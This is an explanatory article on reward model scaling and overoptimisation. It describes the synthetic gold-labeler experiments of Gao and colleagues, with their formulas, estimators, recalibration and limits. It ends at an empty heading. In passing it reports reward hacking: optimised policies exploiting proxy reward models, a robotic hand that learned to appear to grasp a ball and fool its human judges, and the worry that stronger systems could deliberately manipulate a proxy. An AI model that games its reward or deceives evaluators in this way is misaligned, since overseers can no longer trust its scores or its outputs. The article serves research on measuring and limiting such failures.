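# Reward model scaling measured against a synthetic gold labeler, and how far the results carry over to human preferences

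## Why would one reward model stand in for human judges?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons, each made up of one prompt, two answers and a label for which answer a person preferred. They then use the scores to steer another language model, the policy, which writes the answers. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits tasks where people can tell which of two answers is better but nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good.

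A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people who labeled its training data, so anyone building one wants to know how much a larger model or more comparisons would improve the approximation. Some of the most detailed measurements come from experiments that involve hardly any people. One large reward model, the gold model, supplies the labels, and researchers treat its scores as the truth. Smaller proxy reward models learn from those labels. Researchers use this design because of how reward models work and what it costs to measure them.

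### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired contests. It gives each answer a hidden strength $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each is predicted to be preferred with probability 0.5. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers have to fix it by convention before they compare two reward models.

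To build one, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of the finished text into a single number. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the loss is

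$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

A reward model that scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one has a loss of 0.31 on that comparison. If it scores the rejected answer one point higher, the loss is 1.31. A model that has learned nothing and scores both answers equally has a loss of $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, which researchers use as the chance level when they interpret reported losses. They also report agreement, the share of held-out comparisons on which the reward model and the labeler prefer the same answer, where chance is 50%.

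### Two ways to use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

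Both methods move the distribution of answers away from where it started, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimised one. In words: draw an answer from the optimised policy, work out how many times likelier it is now than it was at the start, take the natural logarithm, and average over many answers. The unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, gives a handy way to read the number. If optimisation amounts to sampling until an answer lands in some chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance of landing there on one try. Insisting on an answer from the best 1% costs $-\ln 0.01$, or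 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n does something close to taking the top $1/n$ of answers, which would suggest a divergence of $\ln n$. The standard formula is slightly smaller:

$$D_{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The correction follows from the kept answer's rank by reward. Let $u$ be that answer's position among all possible answers, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The largest of $n$ random draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at position $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. Under that density, $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/n$, so the average of $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ is $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - (n-1)/n$.

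For $n = 4$ the formula gives 0.64 nats, for $n = 1{,}000$ about 5.9, and for $n = 60{,}000$ about 10. Divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, so each additional nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers quote it as an exact value. The paper's counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. Its true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above treats all $n$ draws as different answers, so it fails when answers repeat. Repeats are rare in longer free text, where the formula is close, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

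OpenAI reported that, on tasks such as summarisation, it could typically use reinforcement learning to move a policy about 10 nats of KL divergence from its starting point before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need some 60,000 samples per prompt to move as far. Reinforcement learning also improves quality less per nat. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward looked about equally good to human judges, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. KL divergence is therefore a fair way to compare runs of one method but a poor way to compare different methods.

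### When a higher score means a worse answer

In an invented help desk example, people compared pairs of replies, mostly between 40 and 120 words long. Within that range, the longer reply was usually fuller and better. The proxy trained on these comparisons learned only to give one point for every 50 words. Replies actually improve with length up to about 200 words, after which customers stop reading. Best-of-n against this proxy goes as follows.

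| Replies drawn (n) | Words in the kept reply | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 120 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 200 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 7.0 | 1.1 |

The proxy score rises steadily down the whole table, but true quality peaks around the third row and falls with further optimisation. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the kept replies score better on the proxy for any prompt, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

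Random error in the proxy would not be enough to produce the last row. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the paper that introduced the gold-model experiments, work through the case where the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An answer that stands $s$ points above average on the proxy then stands, on average, this far above average in truth:

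$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Gains shrink but never turn into losses, so Gao and colleagues attribute the declines they measured mainly to optimisation pushing the answers outside the range the proxy trained on, where its rules of thumb no longer hold.

Overoptimisation also occurs when people are the judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against one reward model, each with a different penalty on KL divergence, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labelers' preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and with the heaviest the two were anti-correlated. Because all the policies were trained against a single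 reward model, the experiment does not show how the turning point moves with the reward model's size or the amount of data.

### What it would cost to ask people

Measuring how reward models scale takes many human judgments because the effects are small. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If a reward model agrees with people 65% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 2,500 comparisons has a standard error of nearly one point, about as large as the gain from doubling the data. Reducing the error to a quarter of a point takes around 40,000 comparisons. The whole published dataset has 64,832, and collecting the training set took thousands of labeler hours.

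The same test set of comparisons can be used to evaluate many reward models, but judgments of the final answers can't be reused, because each proxy leads to new answers at each strength of optimisation. A modest study with eight proxies, ten strengths of optimisation and 2,500 judgments at each point needs 200,000 judgments. According to Lambert, a human preference in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a label from a frontier AI model costs under a cent. The study would therefore cost about $200,000 or more with human judges and under $2,000 with a model. Human data also arrives slowly. Lambert says a typical contract delivers it in weekly batches over about six weeks, and researchers throw out much of the early material.

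The advantage of a gold model is clearest in best-of-$n$. A standard estimator takes one batch of $N$ answers to a prompt and estimates the expected result for every $n$ up to $N$, by working out how often each answer would rank first among all possible subsets of size $n$. But the estimator needs a true score for the answers in the batch, and Gao and colleagues ran it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Scoring tens of thousands of answers to each of many prompts is routine for a reward model but infeasible for a team of labelers.

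### The loop

The synthetic method uses a reward model instead of people to label the training data and evaluate the results, the two tasks where costs add up. It has five steps.

1. Researchers train a large reward model on human comparisons, or take an existing one, and freeze it. This is the gold model. Its scores count as the truth from here on, and no human judgment enters the experiment after this step.
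2. The policy writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts.
3. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the higher score becomes the label. Such labels are noise-free, in that they always name the answer with the higher gold score. A variant draws the label at random from the Bradley–Terry probability, so that close pairs sometimes get the "wrong" label, as they would from people.
4. Researchers train proxy reward models on these labels, varying the size of the proxy, the number of comparisons or both. The proxies have access to the labels and never to the gold scores themselves.
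5. They optimise against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and have the gold model score the answers that come out. Plotting gold score and proxy score against KL divergence shows how far the two drift apart and where the gold score peaks.

Gao and colleagues ran this loop with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and smaller proxies. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same method with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

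The synthetic setup changes what the proxy learns. In ordinary RLHF, a neural network learns to predict human preferences. Here it learns to predict another neural network, often one with similar architecture and pretraining, whose preferences are by construction ones that a reward model can represent. Suppose the experiments show that larger proxies hold up better under optimisation. If this is because larger networks are better at learning preferences, the result should carry over to human labels. But larger proxies may instead hold up better because they are closer in size and kind to the gold model, and so better able to reproduce its scores, including its mistakes. In that case, we could infer little from the result about human preferences. Gao and colleagues raised a version of this doubt themselves, warning that the synthetic setting might not transfer because reward models correlate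 substantially with one another. For each finding, researchers therefore need to ask whether it applies to reward models in general or only to one model copying another.

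## How was the original experiment built?

Gao and colleagues used the setting of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The prompts asked for a broad range of writing and question-answering tasks. Every network in the study, whether it wrote answers or scored them, used the GPT-3 architecture and started from a pretrained GPT-3 model. To make the starting policies, the team trained GPT-3 models for two passes over example answers that people had written. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and a second had 6 billion.

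### The gold model

The gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from the InstructGPT work of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of about 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the dataset has far more comparisons than prompts. When ranking, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward models at 6 billion parameters to save computation and because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

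The contract labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on data from four fifths of the labelers predicted those labelers' preferences 72.4% of the time, and the remaining labelers' preferences 69.6% of the time. Such a model agrees with its labelers about as often as they agree with one another. The experiment treats its predictions as always correct, even though they differ from the labelers' preferences on more than a quarter of pairs.

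The gold model also has to be bigger than the proxy models that learn from it. The reason, according to Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a later study with the same design, is that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and a large gold model is similarly too complex for small proxies to capture.

### The proxies and their training data

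The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, or from 1/2,000 to half the size of the gold model. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies, found that both were close to chance and off the trend of the others, and left them out. Excluding models that learned almost nothing is reasonable, but it means that the team set the lower end of the range after seeing the results, and that the smooth trends they report start at the size where proxies begin to work.

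The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers. The team trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out the other 10,000 to measure each proxy's loss.

Because the answers come from the policy itself, a proxy trains on the kind of text that optimisation starts from and on very little of the kind it ends with. Of the 180,000 answers in the training set, on average only three rank in the top 1/60,000 for their prompt. Best-of-60,000 searches for such answers on every prompt, so the proxy has to score them after training on almost nothing similar.

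From this base the team ran four sweeps.

| What they varied | What they held fixed |
|---|---|
| Proxy size, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Policy of 1.2 billion, 90,000 training comparisons |
| Number of comparisons | Proxy of 12 million (for best-of-n they also ran every combination of proxy size and data size) |
| Policy size, 1.2 or 6 billion | Proxy of 12 million, then the same again with 3 billion |
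| Strength of a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning | Policy and proxy both 1.2 billion |

The study's main results come from the first two sweeps, which showed that larger proxies and more comparisons both raise the gold score that optimisation can reach. In the policy sweep, the 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation. More surprisingly, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

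### Labels that are never wrong

The gold model's labels are noise-free, so the answer with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. An answer that scores 0.9 beats one that scores 0.8, just as a 3 beats a −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.52, so a labeler who followed the formula would pick the lower-scoring answer almost half the time.

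Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels from these probabilities but got noisier results, so they kept the deterministic rule. The choice matters a good deal because two answers from one policy are often close in quality. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels this way for 300,000 comparisons from their own gold model, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones, the same rate as if the answers in every pair differed by 0.68 points in gold score.

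A deterministic label shows which answer the gold labeler scored higher, but not by how much. The proxy can still infer margins across many comparisons, because an answer that is only slightly better than average will lose to many others. Human labels are noisy, so these proxies also had cleaner training data than reward models trained on human preferences.

### Putting every score on one scale

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the team shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy's answers score zero on average. Every curve therefore starts at zero, and a gold score above zero means an improvement on the starting policy.

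Gao and colleagues also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation to give them a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's average. They later decided this step was unnecessary but left it in.

The third adjustment, recalibration, corrects overconfidence caused by the deterministic labels. If the gold scores of two answers differ by 0.5, the gold model's confidence in the better one is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, but the label records only which answer won. A proxy that ranks the pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between its own scores, and no label penalises this. If that gap reaches 2, the proxy's confidence is 0.88, which is far too high even though the order is right.

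To correct this, the team multiplied all of a proxy's scores by one constant. They chose the constant that minimised the loss on a validation set with soft labels, meaning that the target for each pair was the gold model's probability (0.62 in the example) in place of a bare win. Written out for a pair with soft label $p$ and proxy gap $g$, the constant $k$ minimises the average of

$$-\,p \ln \sigma(kg) - (1-p)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(kg)\bigr)$$

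For the example pair alone, the best $k$ is 0.25, which brings the gap of 2 back to 0.5. Over thousands of pairs, some of which the proxy gets wrong, the best single $k$ is a compromise across all of them.

Recalibration multiplies the proxy scores by a positive constant, which doesn't change the order of the answers. Best-of-n therefore picks the same answers, with the same gold scores, before and after recalibration. The height of the proxy curve does change, which matters because Gao and colleagues treat the gap between the proxy and gold curves as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. Without recalibration, this gap would partly reflect how overconfident each proxy was.

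They made all these adjustments after the runs had finished. They expected this to make no difference to reinforcement learning, because the Adam optimiser they used is insensitive to the scale of the loss, though they allowed for slight effects from details of the algorithm.

Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the soft labels use gold scores from before or after rescaling to unit variance, so anyone repeating the work has to choose. If the raw gold scores have a standard deviation of 2, a raw lead of 1 gives a soft label of 0.73, while the rescaled lead of 0.5 gives 0.62. The choice would change the scale of all the proxy curves but not the gold curves.

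### One pool of answers for every n

To draw a best-of-n curve, the team needed the average gold score of the answer that the proxy scores highest among $n$ answers, for $n$ from 1 to 60,000. The obvious method is inefficient because it uses $n$ answers for each measurement and doesn't reuse them for the next value of $n$. It draws $n$ answers, looks up the gold score of the one the proxy scores highest, and repeats until the average settles.

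The estimator that Gao and colleagues used instead, which reuses one pool of $N$ answers, comes from an appendix to Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), *WebGPT*, a paper about a question-answering model that browses the web. Sort the pool by proxy score, from worst to best, and let $G_i$ be the gold score of the answer in position $i$. The estimate for any $n$ up to $N$ is a weighted average of these gold scores:

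$$\hat{G}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of all possible groups of $n$ answers in which answer $i$ ranks first. This happens when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ answers ranked below it, which is true of $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ groups. Any $n$ answers from the pool are as fair a sample of the policy as $n$ fresh ones, so the average over all groups is an unbiased estimate.

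Here is an invented pool of four answers.

| Answer, ranked by proxy | Proxy score | Gold score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | −1.1 | −1.0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (best) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Expected gold score** | | | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
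| **Expected proxy score** | | | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

For $n = 2$ there are six possible pairs. Answer 4 wins three of them, answer 3 wins two and answer 2 wins one, so the expected gold score is $(1 \times 0.0 + 2 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.2)/6 = 0.37$. Repeating this calculation for each column gives an overoptimisation curve from four answers, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score peaks at $n = 2$.

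In the original use of the estimator, Nakano and colleagues used one reward model to choose the answers and a second, trained on a separate part of the human data, to score them. The results predicted human preferences well up to $n = 64$. Nakano and colleagues expected the prediction to become too optimistic at larger $n$, because the second model would eventually be overoptimised as well. A gold-model experiment does not have this limit, because the gold score is defined as the truth.

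The estimator is noisy at the right-hand end of the curve, where $n$ equals $N$ and all the weight falls on one answer per prompt, so the result has to be averaged over many prompts. Extending the curve to large $n$ also still takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues stopped at $n = 12{,}500$ and needed about 700 hours on A100 GPUs to generate that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with both models.

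For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence on the horizontal axis with the standard formula instead of measuring it. Beirami and colleagues later showed that this formula gives an upper bound. Gao and colleagues used a square-root scale because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. When readers asked why they had used KL divergence, they replied that it was mostly because earlier work did. They chose a formula for the best-of-n gold curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ before running the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, so the later data tested the formula's predictions.

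### The reinforcement learning runs

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with mostly default settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they had added a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero except in the sweep that studied it. In that sweep, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without a measurable gain in gold score, and its effect on the gold score was like stopping the run early. They cautioned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the settings.

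PPO also limits how far the policy can move in a single update, which slows its divergence from the starting policy. The team could not explain why this built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

### What the design cannot see

Some of the limits that Gao and colleagues list concern what the experiment covered. They used one family of prompts, although they saw visually similar results in the WebGPT setting. They tried two policy sizes and two optimisation methods. They collected comparisons once, before optimisation began, whereas developers often gather new ones from the improved policy and retrain the reward model as they go. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. A more capable system might do so, and they advise caution about extrapolating their curves to such systems.

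The main limitation they name concerns the labels. When people supply the labels, optimisation can go wrong in two ways: the reward model can differ from the labels, and the labels can differ from what people actually want. The second happened in an early experiment with human feedback, where a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball and fooled the people judging it by eye. A gold-model experiment measures the first difference and sets the second to zero.

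One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among answers from the 1.2-billion policy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, so the gold score reflected the proxy's mistake. Best-of-30,000 then returned a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. By the experiment's standard, the pothole answer is better than the sponge, and no measurement inside the experiment could count it as a failure. Gao and colleagues present the example to show that results for single prompts are less tidy than averages, and one riddle can't show how often the gold model errs.

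Gao and colleagues also warn that the results might not transfer because reward models correlate with one another. This applies to their own models, since the gold model and the proxies share an architecture and a family of pretrained models. If both overrate answers that sound confident, a policy that learns to sound confident will raise the proxy and gold scores together, even if people would judge its answers to be worse. In the version published at ICML in 2023, they add that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

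That last warning applies to the size sweep because the study has only one gold model. Across the whole range, larger proxies are also closer to the gold model in size. Separating the two factors would require repeating the sweep with a gold model of a different size.

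## What happens when the proxy gets larger?

In Gao and colleagues' size sweep, the gold score generally rose and then fell. Larger proxies reached higher peaks at larger KL divergences. Two short formulas, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning, fit these curves well, so changes in two coefficients describe most of what the sweep found about size.

### The two formulas

Both formulas measure how far optimisation has moved the policy by the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$. For best-of-n, the average gold score is

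$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each proxy has its own fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial slope of the gold score, and the slope falls by $2\beta$ per unit of $d$, so the curve is a parabola. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ is the gold score at one nat, where $d = 1$ and the logarithm is zero. The term subtracted from $\alpha$ then grows only with $\log d$, so the decline is more gradual. The logarithm is natural, but another base would only rescale $\beta$.

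The coefficients for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are hard to compare, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Without a penalty, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods look more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, but reinforcement learning still starts with a wider gap between the two scores and later peaks at a higher gold score.

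A known defect of the reinforcement learning formula is its infinite slope at $d = 0$. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails near the origin, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

### Why the climb is proportional to d

A result from Aouad and colleagues helps explain why the square root of the divergence is the natural scale. Their argument starts from a standard inequality that holds for any quantity $f$ computed from an answer:

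$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{f}\right]$$

Let $f = t(r - \mu)$, where $r$ is an answer's gold score, $\mu$ is the starting policy's average and $t$ is any positive number. If the starting policy's gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Writing $K$ for the divergence and dividing by $t$ gives

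$$\text{gain in gold score} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, or $1.41\,\sigma d$. If the scores are normal, no optimisation method can exceed this bound, whatever reward model it uses.

Since Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to unit variance, the bound limits $\alpha$ to about 1.41 for best-of-n. Selecting with the gold model itself comes close to this limit. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 answers is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean at $d = 2.43$, a gain of 1.33 per unit of $d$. A proxy with an $\alpha$ of 0.6 would therefore initially achieve less than half the gain possible with the gold model.

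The defect in the reinforcement learning formula matters little in practice. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula exceeds the same ceiling only when $d$ is below 0.026, which corresponds to a KL divergence of less than a thousandth of a nat.

### How the coefficients move with size

For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters in the proxy, so each doubling in size shifts a coefficient by about the same amount. $\beta$ falls as the proxy grows. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that they could use one value of $\alpha$ for every size, so only $\beta$ varies with size.

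The sweep covers about ten doublings. Within that range, one can fit the coefficients at a few sizes and interpolate to predict the gold score that a size in between will reach. Extrapolating beyond the range is riskier, because a $\beta$ that drops by a fixed amount per doubling reaches zero at some finite size. From there on the best-of-n formula has no peak, so the logarithmic trend cannot hold indefinitely. The largest proxies may also do better partly because they are close to the gold model in size.

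### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by experimenting with the curves from their size and data sweeps. They settled on the best-of-n parabola using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and a later run up to $n = 60{,}000$ followed it. That run used sixty times as many samples but extended $d$, the variable in the formula, by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. It was still a real test of the formula, since a parabola fitted to noisy data could easily have missed.

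The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. In the version published in 2023, Gao and colleagues say they chose that formula after seeing the entire dataset. They then fitted its coefficients to the low-divergence part of each curve and checked the fit against the rest. This shows that the early part of a run can predict the later part once the shape of the curve is known, but not that the shape would have been guessed in advance.

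### Where the peak falls

The best-of-n peak follows from setting the slope of $\alpha d - \beta d^2$ to zero:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

Putting this back into the formula gives the height:

$$R(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

Gao and colleagues plot the maximum gold score that the formula predicts for each proxy size, and the plot's caption gives this maximum as $\alpha/2\beta$. That is the position of the peak, and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Since $\alpha$ is score per unit of $d$ and $\beta$ is score per unit of $d^2$, $\alpha/2\beta$ is a distance. The caption is the same in the 2022 and 2023 versions. The error may be only in the caption, or the plotted values may themselves be peak positions. The mix-up would matter most if $\alpha$ varies a lot with proxy size,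 because the height is $\alpha/2$ times the position.

The paper shows its fitted coefficients only as plots, so this example uses illustrative values. Two proxies both have $\alpha = 0.6$, but the smaller has $\beta = 0.25$ and the larger has $\beta = 0.125$.

| Answers drawn (n) | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
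| 100 | 1.90 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.60 | 0.65 |

The smaller proxy peaks at $d = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, with a height of $0.36/1 = 0.36$, and the larger proxy peaks at $d = 2.4$, with a height of 0.72. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The divergence at the peak is the square of the distance, so it quadruples, from 1.4 to 5.8 nats. The smaller proxy does best at about 10 answers per prompt and the larger at about 860. At $n = 4$, however, the two are hard to tell apart, so a developer who only ever samples a few answers would gain little from the larger proxy.

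Because the curve is a parabola, the gold score falls back to zero when $d$ is twice its value at the peak. With the smaller proxy, best-of-1,000 is past that point, so its answers are slightly worse than the policy's first answer.

For reinforcement learning the same calculation gives

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}$$

Here $\beta$ sits inside an exponential, so the location of the peak is very sensitive to it. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, again invented, the peak is at 7.4 nats with a gold score of 0.68. Reducing $\beta$ by a tenth moves the peak to 11.5 nats, an increase of more than half, but raises the gold score by only about 12%, to 0.76. An estimate of $\beta$ that is good enough to predict the best gold score may therefore be far too rough for deciding when to stop training.

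### Reading α as noise

Gao and colleagues also interpret each coefficient using a taxonomy of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. They link $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy score is the true score plus noise and optimisation selects for both.

When the noise is normal and independent of the true score, the share of a proxy lead that is real is the variance of the true score divided by the variance of the proxy score. This ratio is the slope from regressing the true score on the proxy score, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy score. Because the noise is independent, that covariance is just the variance of the true score. Gao and colleagues prove that the result also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal but stays within narrow limits.

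If the noise has a third of the variance of the true score, the ratio is 0.75, and an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score 1.5 points above average. The ratio also determines agreement, the number people usually report for reward models. Under the same assumptions, proxy and truth prefer the same answer in a random pair with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{\text{ratio}})/\pi$, which is 83% for a ratio of 0.75. At 65% agreement the ratio is 0.21, so on average about four fifths of an apparent gain would be noise.

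Gao and colleagues derive $\alpha$ from this ratio using the fact that proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to $d$. If the proxy score rises by 0.8 per unit of $d$ and the ratio is 0.75, the gold score rises by 0.6. They interpret the difference in slope between the proxy score and the linear part of the gold score as the amount lost to noise.

Recalibration makes this harder to apply to the published curves. If a proxy were exactly truth plus noise, the constant that best fitted it to the gold model's soft labels would be near the variance ratio or a little below it. Multiplying the proxy scores by that constant would lower their slope from 0.8 to about 0.6, the slope of the gold line, so noise of this kind would leave almost no gap between the two. Gao and colleagues did recalibrate their proxies, so any gap in the early part of their curves would need another source, perhaps a difference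 in units between the soft labels and the rescaled gold scores.

### Reading β as failure on unfamiliar answers

Since that kind of noise can't lower the gold score, Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to failures on answers unlike the training data (extremal Goodhart in the taxonomy). They interpret the smooth decrease in $\beta$ with proxy size as a smooth gain in robustness.

They also acknowledge that the noise may break the assumptions of their proof. That possibility deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because noise with a different distribution can produce a peak alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure equal to the true goal plus an independent error. With normal errors, selecting more strictly on the measure steadily raised the average goal. The paper also considers a goal limited to values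 between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law, under which very large values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. In that case the average goal rose and then dropped sharply, even though the standard deviation of the errors was only 1/256 that of the goal. Under strict enough selection, nearly every candidate that passes does so because of one huge error, which carries no information about the goal.

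That model contains no training distribution and no unfamiliar answers, so a peak in the gold score doesn't prove that the proxy failed outside its training range. But the score in the model falls only to the average of an unselected candidate, which would be a gold score of zero on the scale used here. Independent errors of this kind can't explain a gold score that keeps falling below zero, as the fitted parabola eventually does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to let the error depend on the goal, with the largest errors on the worst candidates, to get an unlimited loss.

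Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined whether real reward models have such errors. They proved that if the error is independent of true quality and its extreme values are rare enough, weakening the KL penalty during optimisation raises true quality without limit. They then measured two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked close to normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extremely high scores also found little. A policy that used the best such sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original policy and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

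Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues measured come from errors that depend on true quality, since independent errors would not cause them. That supports reading $\beta$ as a systematic failure, but only indirectly, because Kwa and colleagues observed the distribution of scores, not of errors. They also did not test OpenAI's reward models, whose errors, they concede, might have heavier tails.

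### Can the two be separated?

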